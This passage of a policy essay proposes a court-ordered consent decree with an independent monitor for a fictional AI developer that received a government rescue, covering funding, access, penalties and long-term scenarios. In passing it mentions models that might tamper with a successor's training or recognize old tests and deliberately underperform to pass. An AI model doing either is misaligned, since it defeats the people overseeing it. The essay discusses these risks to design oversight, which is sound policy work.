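The team may not need thirty specialists at first. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 28 weeks of one person's work. Thirty specialists, each working 45 weeks a year, could complete roughly 49 projects of that size, far more than one developer is likely to need. Most of their time would instead go to repeated security tests and model evaluations, so a smaller team could be enough if the drafter required fewer of those.

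METR's independence is harder to settle. It accepts no money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, which is stricter than the usual arrangement for a corporate monitor. But it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models. Gyges pointed out that METR shares a research center with some staff of AI companies, and argued that an accountant with comparable personal ties would have to withdraw from an audit. During the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team had been discussing a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The disclosure was useful, but a ban on such job talks would be simpler.

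An organization that works inside several developers also learns each one's secrets. A rescued company might reasonably object to a monitor whose colleagues work inside a rival, and the rival might object too. Other candidates have narrower experience. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. A monitor could hire from such organizations for particular tests and keep a small permanent staff, while a panel like Microsoft's technical committee supervised the work.

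Attackers will target the monitor because its access to the developer's systems is valuable. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and had later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working on the developer's own computers, as METR's team at Anthropic does, reduces the amount of sensitive material that leaves the company. But the developer may then be able to see what the monitor searches for, so the order should forbid the developer from looking.

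### What AI tools could do

AI could take over much of the reading, but its rate of false alarms would matter as much as its ability to spot breaches. Suppose a developer's systems produce a million log entries a day, too many for any human team to read, and ten of them show a breach. An AI tool that flags 90 percent of the real breaches and wrongly flags one harmless entry in a thousand would pass on about 1,009 entries, nine of them real. A few people could check that many in a day. If the tool wrongly flagged one harmless entry in a hundred, they would have about 10,000 to check and would probably start skipping some.

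The monitor can measure both by planting fake breaches in the logs. If it plants 50 and the tool flags 45, the tool catches roughly 90 percent of breaches of that type. The test is less informative about breaches nobody thought to imitate.

A monitor would be unwise to rely on the developer's own models for this work. METR used free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyze data, and this may have done no harm. But a model could share the blind spots of the system it is checking, and the developer can change or withdraw it. A monitor could instead run a model from another developer on its own computers and have a second model check a sample of the results.

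AI tools are best suited to checking what the developer has done and which controls are in place, because a person can confirm each finding by opening the record or trying the door. They can also rerun a capability test many times at low cost, though people would still have to choose the method. A named person who can explain the decision to a court should still judge whether a risk is acceptable.

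## A worked example: terms for a rescued AI developer

The existing proposals closest to this arrangement would place outside evaluators inside every leading AI developer, whether or not it had been rescued. The example below borrows a few terms from those proposals, and the rest of the draft is original. Alder, the developer in the example, is fictional.

### Proposals for resident evaluators

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for every leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whatever its rivals did.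 Gyges rejected the comparison because a bank can't send its regulator away.

Other developers soon made voluntary promises too. President Trump and leading AI executives agreed at the White House on September 29 on safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

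OpenAI's pilot with outside assessors shows what a company may ask for when it can choose the terms. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. Under the conditions Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo therefore couldn't report a skipped test on an engineer's word alone. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined.

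Anthropic has also written a draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes it. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. Developers could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of certain disasters would have 72 hours to report it. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

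On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for federal legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of overall development. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The proposals' chances may improve when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, though *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) noted that the White House might still resist.

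A law covering every developer would be better than a decree covering one, but a developer could need rescuing before Congress passes such a law. Its rescuers would then have to write the terms themselves.

### The draft

Suppose Alder earns $10 billion a year and in early 2027 can no longer pay for its computing. The Treasury lends it $20 billion. Alder had told customers that it tested every model for dangerous capabilities before release, but it had skipped the tests for two models. That false statement gives the FTC and California a real claim against it.

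| Choice | Clause in plain words | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The FTC and California sue over the false statement and file an agreed consent decree the same day. The Treasury pays out the loan only after the judge enters the decree. | The DOJ withdrew from the Minneapolis police decree before the judge had approved it. |
| Length | Twenty years. From year ten, Alder can ask the judge to end the decree on certified results. | Boeing's three-year term ended two days after a door plug blew off one of its planes. |
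| Conditions covered | Alder tests every model before anyone outside the training team uses it. No one copies model weights off approved servers without two officers' written approval. Alder reports serious incidents within 72 hours. | Facebook's 2012 duty to run a "reasonably designed" program was very hard to test. |
| Appointment | Alder names one expert and California another, and those two choose a third. The judge appoints all three, who act as the monitor and hire staff. | Microsoft's technical committee found serious faults although Microsoft had helped choose it. |
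| Payment | $205 million of the loan goes into a fund, enough for five years. Alder then pays up to 1 percent of its revenue each year. An independent trustee pays the monitor. | Apple's monitor complained that the company withheld payment because it disliked a report. |
| Access | The monitor sees whatever Alder's own safety researchers can see, including unreleased models, and receives logs as the systems write them. A retired judge settles disputes within 14 days. | Volkswagen's monitor could not force the company to hand over documents. |
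| Reporting | The monitor reports after each training run, first internal use, release or incident, and every three months. The judge, the FTC, California and Alder receive each report at the same time. The public gets a yearly summary with figures. | The report on HSBC stayed sealed, so the bank decided how much the public learned. |
| Response to a finding | If a model missed or failed a required test, Alder takes it out of use until it passes. Alder can refuse other advice but must give the judge its reasons. | Boeing can reject its consultant's advice, and no judge hears why. |
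| Penalty | Alder pays a quarter of an average day's revenue for each violation. | Google took in the amount of its 2012 penalty in about five hours. |
| Change and ending | The monitor can update the technical tests. Only the judge can change or end anything else, after public notice and after hearing from the monitor. | A judge kept TikTok's decree in force when the company and the DOJ both wanted to end it. |

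The decree would also bind Alder's subsidiaries and anyone who buys its AI business, to avoid a gap like the one at Porsche.

Three of the clauses need exact wording. The first separates the duty from the debt:

> Alder owes these duties because it has settled the claims in the complaint, not because it owes money. The duties continue in full if Alder repays, refinances or defaults on the loan, or if the Treasury forgives it. The parties expect repayment, changes of owner and administration, and much stronger models. None of these events alone is a reason to change or end this decree.

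The second clause lets the tests change while the duty to test stays the same:

> The annex lists each danger, the test for it and the score a model may not exceed. The monitor shall review the annex every six months and may propose a new test for any listed danger. A test at least as strict as the old one takes effect when either the FTC or California approves it. A more lenient test takes effect only when the FTC, California and the judge all approve it. Alder may take an objection to the retired judge but shall run the new test in the meantime.

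The third sets the method of counting:

> If anyone outside the training team uses a model that has not passed its required tests, each day of use is one violation for that model, regardless of the number of users. Each successful copy of the monitor's dummy file is one violation. Each day Alder refuses the monitor access is one violation, unless the retired judge finds the refusal justified.

A quarter of Alder's average daily revenue is about $6.85 million. If Alder kept an untested model on sale for 400 days, it would owe about $2.7 billion, compared with $21.2 million under an FTC order that counts violations by the day. If the model added 5 percent to revenue, the penalty would be five times the revenue from it, and breaking the rule would be profitable only if the chance of getting caught were below one in five. A model that brought in more than a quarter of Alder's revenue would earn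 more than the penalty, so the judge would still need the power to impose larger fines for contempt.

The tests also need a deadline, because waiting costs Alder sales. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposed federal framework under which the government's evaluators could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if the evaluators ran out of time. Under such a rule, a shortage of staff could let models be released before testing was finished. Alder's monitor would have 21 days per model. If the monitor needed longer, Alder would have to wait or ask the retired judge for permission to release the model.

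The draft depends heavily on Alder's false statement. Without it, the government would have to rely on either a statute passed for the rescue or a contract, which is easier to waive and harder to enforce.

### Year two: Alder repays the loan

Alder repays all $20 billion in 2028. The loan agreement ends and the Treasury has no further role. The decree continues, and the fund still holds more than three years of the monitor's budget.

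Alder could ask the judge to release it from the decree, arguing that the emergency is over. But Alder agreed in writing that it expected to repay, and under *Rufo* a company ordinarily can't rely on a change it expected. The FTC and California can both oppose the request. The Treasury can't trade the safety terms for early repayment, as it might have done with a contract, because the Treasury is not a party to the decree.

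The weak point in these terms is that Alder's staff can leave. Its shareholders could fund a new company, hire Alder's best researchers and leave Alder with the decree and an aging model. A judge can bind people who knowingly help a company evade an order, but would first have to decide that this was evasion and not ordinary competition for staff. The monitor could report a sudden wave of departures but could not stop it.

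### Year three: a new administration wants to end the decree

A president who takes office in January 2029 replaces the FTC's leadership, and the agency joins Alder in asking the judge to end the decree. Both argue that the decree holds back an American company.

The judge would probably want evidence, as Judge Wu did with TikTok, and this time a monitor could supply it. If the monitor's reports showed two missed tests the previous year, the request would probably fail. California could oppose it and, as a party to the decree, could also ask for penalties if the FTC stopped enforcing the terms. The tests can be updated with California's approval alone, so the FTC couldn't let the annex go out of date by ignoring the monitor's proposals.

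Congress could weaken this protection by barring states from regulating advanced AI (preemption). Anthropic's draft bill would preempt some state AI laws, Bot Mutiny reported. Amodei's November essay instead argues that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed and wanted any preemption to be as narrow as possible. A broad preemption law would give Alder a significant change in the law to cite to the judge, though it wouldn't automatically cancel the decree. California might then lose its part in the case, leaving only an FTC that no longer wants to enforce the decree.

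A governor or attorney general who wanted Alder to expand in California could also change sides. The judge would then hear from the monitor and any members of the public who responded to the notice, but no party would defend the decree.

### Year five: Alder refuses access to an unreleased model

In 2031 the monitor learns that Alder is training a new model and asks to test it. Alder refuses. It says the model is only an experiment and that the training method is its most valuable secret.

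Access at this stage matters because a test just before release can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, and that the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may appear while a company uses a model internally, for instance if the model tampers with its successor's training.

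Under the draft, the monitor takes the dispute to the retired judge, who has 14 days to decide. Meanwhile, only the training team may use the model. Trade secrets are a poor reason for refusing, since the monitor works on Alder's own computers and must keep what it learns confidential. If Alder loses on the last day, it owes penalties for 14 violations, or about $96 million at its 2027 revenue, whereas Volkswagen would have owed nothing that early. If Alder still refuses, the FTC or California can ask the court to hold it in contempt.

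This works only if the monitor knows that the model exists. Alder could hide a small model fairly easily, but a large training run is harder to conceal. Running 50,000 chips for 30 days at $3 per chip per hour costs $108 million, and a monitor who can see computing records should notice a gap of that size. The decree therefore has to include the right to see those records, or Alder could withdraw them as Anthropic did during METR's assessment.

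Alder would have a better reason to refuse if it were building the model for the military and the work were classified. The monitor's staff and the retired judge might lack the security clearance to examine it. The parties could reduce this problem by choosing at least one panel member who already has clearance, but officials can revoke a clearance. An administration that failed to end the decree in court might find revoking clearances an easier way to limit it.

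### Year eight: the tests are obsolete

By 2034 the 2027 tests are useless. Suppose the limit on a test of dangerous knowledge is a score of 50, and every model on the market can now score 95. If the annex stays the same, Alder can't release anything, even though blocking its models no longer protects anyone from that knowledge. Alternatively, Alder's models may recognize the old questions as a test and deliberately answer badly. Alder would then pass with a score that doesn't reflect its models' abilities.

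The monitor would replace the tests gradually, during its reviews every six months. It could run an old and a new test on the same three models and publish how the scores compare, so that Alder couldn't easily claim that the limit had secretly become stricter. Alder could object to a new test, but would have to run it until the retired judge decided. The FTC's proposed changes to Meta's order have been pending for more than three years, partly because nobody had settled who could make them.

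A dispute is most likely where the new test is very different from the old one. In the first example, the new limit has to let through models that the old one would have blocked. The retired judge would have to decide, probably with help from outside experts, whether the new limit is more lenient or equally strict about a danger that has changed. That ruling would determine whether the monitor needs one approval or three.

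The annex also can't cover a danger that nobody listed in 2027. The monitor could report such a danger, but only the judge could add it to the decree, and only within the limits of the original complaint. A change in how developers build AI would be a bigger problem. If Alder's systems learn continuously by 2034, there may be no finished model to test and no release date. The drafters could guard against this by requiring a test after every 90 days of use as well as before the first use.

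### How long the decree should last

There are serious objections to the twenty-year term. Few people can predict what an AI developer will be doing in 2047, and a monitor who stays that long may become too close to the company. A shorter term would also be easier to negotiate.

One alternative is a five-year decree that the judge can renew if the government shows cause, such as a recent breach. This forces officials to justify the cost regularly. But an administration that has lost interest can let the decree expire by doing nothing, without having to defend that choice in court.

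Suppose that at each renewal there is a 70 percent chance that the FTC wants to continue, and a 70 percent chance that the judge finds cause if asked. The decree needs three renewals to last twenty years, so its chance of doing so is:

(0.7 × 0.7)³ ≈ 12%

If California can also ask for renewal, and is just as likely to want it, the chance rises to about 26 percent. Suppose a twenty-year decree could end early only if the FTC, California and the judge all agreed, and each had a 30 percent chance of wanting that at each of the same three points. The decree would then have about a 92 percent chance of lasting all twenty years. "Cause" is also an awkward standard for a safety condition, since the government would have no breach to point to if Alder kept every promise because the monitor was watching.

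Another option is to end the decree when the monitor certifies good results, however long that takes. This rewards Alder for improving and spares a careful company years of expense. It works better for conditions that give the monitor many chances to observe a failure. For example, at 20 attempts every three months, the monitor would try to copy the dummy file 240 times in three years. If none succeeded, the true success rate would very probably be below about 1.3 percent.

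Releases are much rarer. If Alder releases four models a year, the monitor can check only 12 releases for skipped tests in three years. A company with a 10 percent chance of skipping a test at each release would still have a perfect record 28 percent of the time (0.9¹²). Over ten years and 40 releases, that falls to about 1.5 percent. Even a perfect record shows only how Alder behaves while it is monitored.

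The draft therefore sets a twenty-year limit but allows the decree to end as early as year ten. To end it early, Alder would have to show the judge results, such as completed tests and failed theft attempts, not just a well-designed program. The judge could first cut the monitor's staff from 30 to 10 for two years and see whether the results held up. If Alder had no such results by year ten, the decree would stay in force without anyone having to renew it.

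### Objections to the draft

A court-appointed monitor would impose costs on Alder that its rivals would not bear. The monitor's staff and computing would cost about $41 million a year. If four releases a year each wait 21 days, and each new model would add 5 percent to revenue, Alder would also lose about $115 million in annual sales. The total is about 1.6 percent of Alder's annual revenue. Over twenty years, these costs have a present value of about $1.9 billion at a 5 percent discount rate.

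The decree isn't unfair to Alder, because those rivals didn't receive a $20 billion loan. If private lenders would have charged Alder 15 percent interest and the Treasury charged 5, the loan saved Alder $2 billion in its first year alone, slightly more than the whole cost of the decree.

It doesn't answer the worry about safety, because if customers switch to a rival that tests less, the public may be no safer. The rescue can't fix that, since only a general law can bind rivals. Such laws may be coming. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. In July, the Massachusetts Senate passed a requirement for independent testing of the most capable models (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent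 AI evals*). But the House version of the bill has no such provision, and the two chambers have until January 5 to agree. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in carrying out its AI law to matter well beyond the state. If a general law ever requires the same test as the decree, one test should satisfy both.

Some engineers would object that the decree would turn safety work into paperwork. Volkswagen wrote or revised nearly 300 policies, and nobody knows how many of them reduced its cars' emissions. To limit paperwork, the draft requires few documents, and the monitor gets the logs directly and runs many of the tests itself. If each of the monitor's 30 specialists took up two hours of Alder's staff time a week for 45 weeks a year, the total would be 2,700 hours, the work of one or two people.

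Outsiders can also make the technical work better. OpenAI's pilot includes Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, and OpenAI's own researchers will use its findings to improve safety. But Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. A monitor that spent its time helping Alder's engineers could end up wanting to work for Alder, so the draft leaves most such advice to others.

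The paperwork objection still has some force. Alder's researchers might concentrate on the dangers listed in the annex and neglect others, because only the annex carries a penalty. Changing the tests often would help, but any list of tests will distort priorities somewhat.

Alder might also refuse the money, as some banks refused TARP funds. Its executives might prefer almost any private offer to twenty years with a monitor. If they found one, the company would survive and taxpayers would save $20 billion. A refusal is more dangerous when there is no private offer, because Alder may be betting that the government fears its collapse too much to insist on the terms. Officials negotiating over a weekend would be tempted to give in.

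Having the terms ready before a crisis would help. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, offers Congress such a plan for the wider economy. As Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash* explains, the plan begins with curbing circular investments and opaque debt and prosecuting any fraud. New Consensus has proposed a "Won't Get Fooled Again Act" to manage future financial crises without rescuing speculators. Scherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, wants policymakers to prepare to resist any demand for a rescue. A government that had credibly prepared to let Alder go bankrupt would find it much easier to insist on a monitor.

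Bankruptcy is also risky because a court might sell Alder's model weights to a buyer who had accepted none of these terms. If the loan were refused, the FTC and California could still sue Alder over the false statement and ask for the same decree, but they would have to win the case or persuade Alder to settle without the loan as an incentive.
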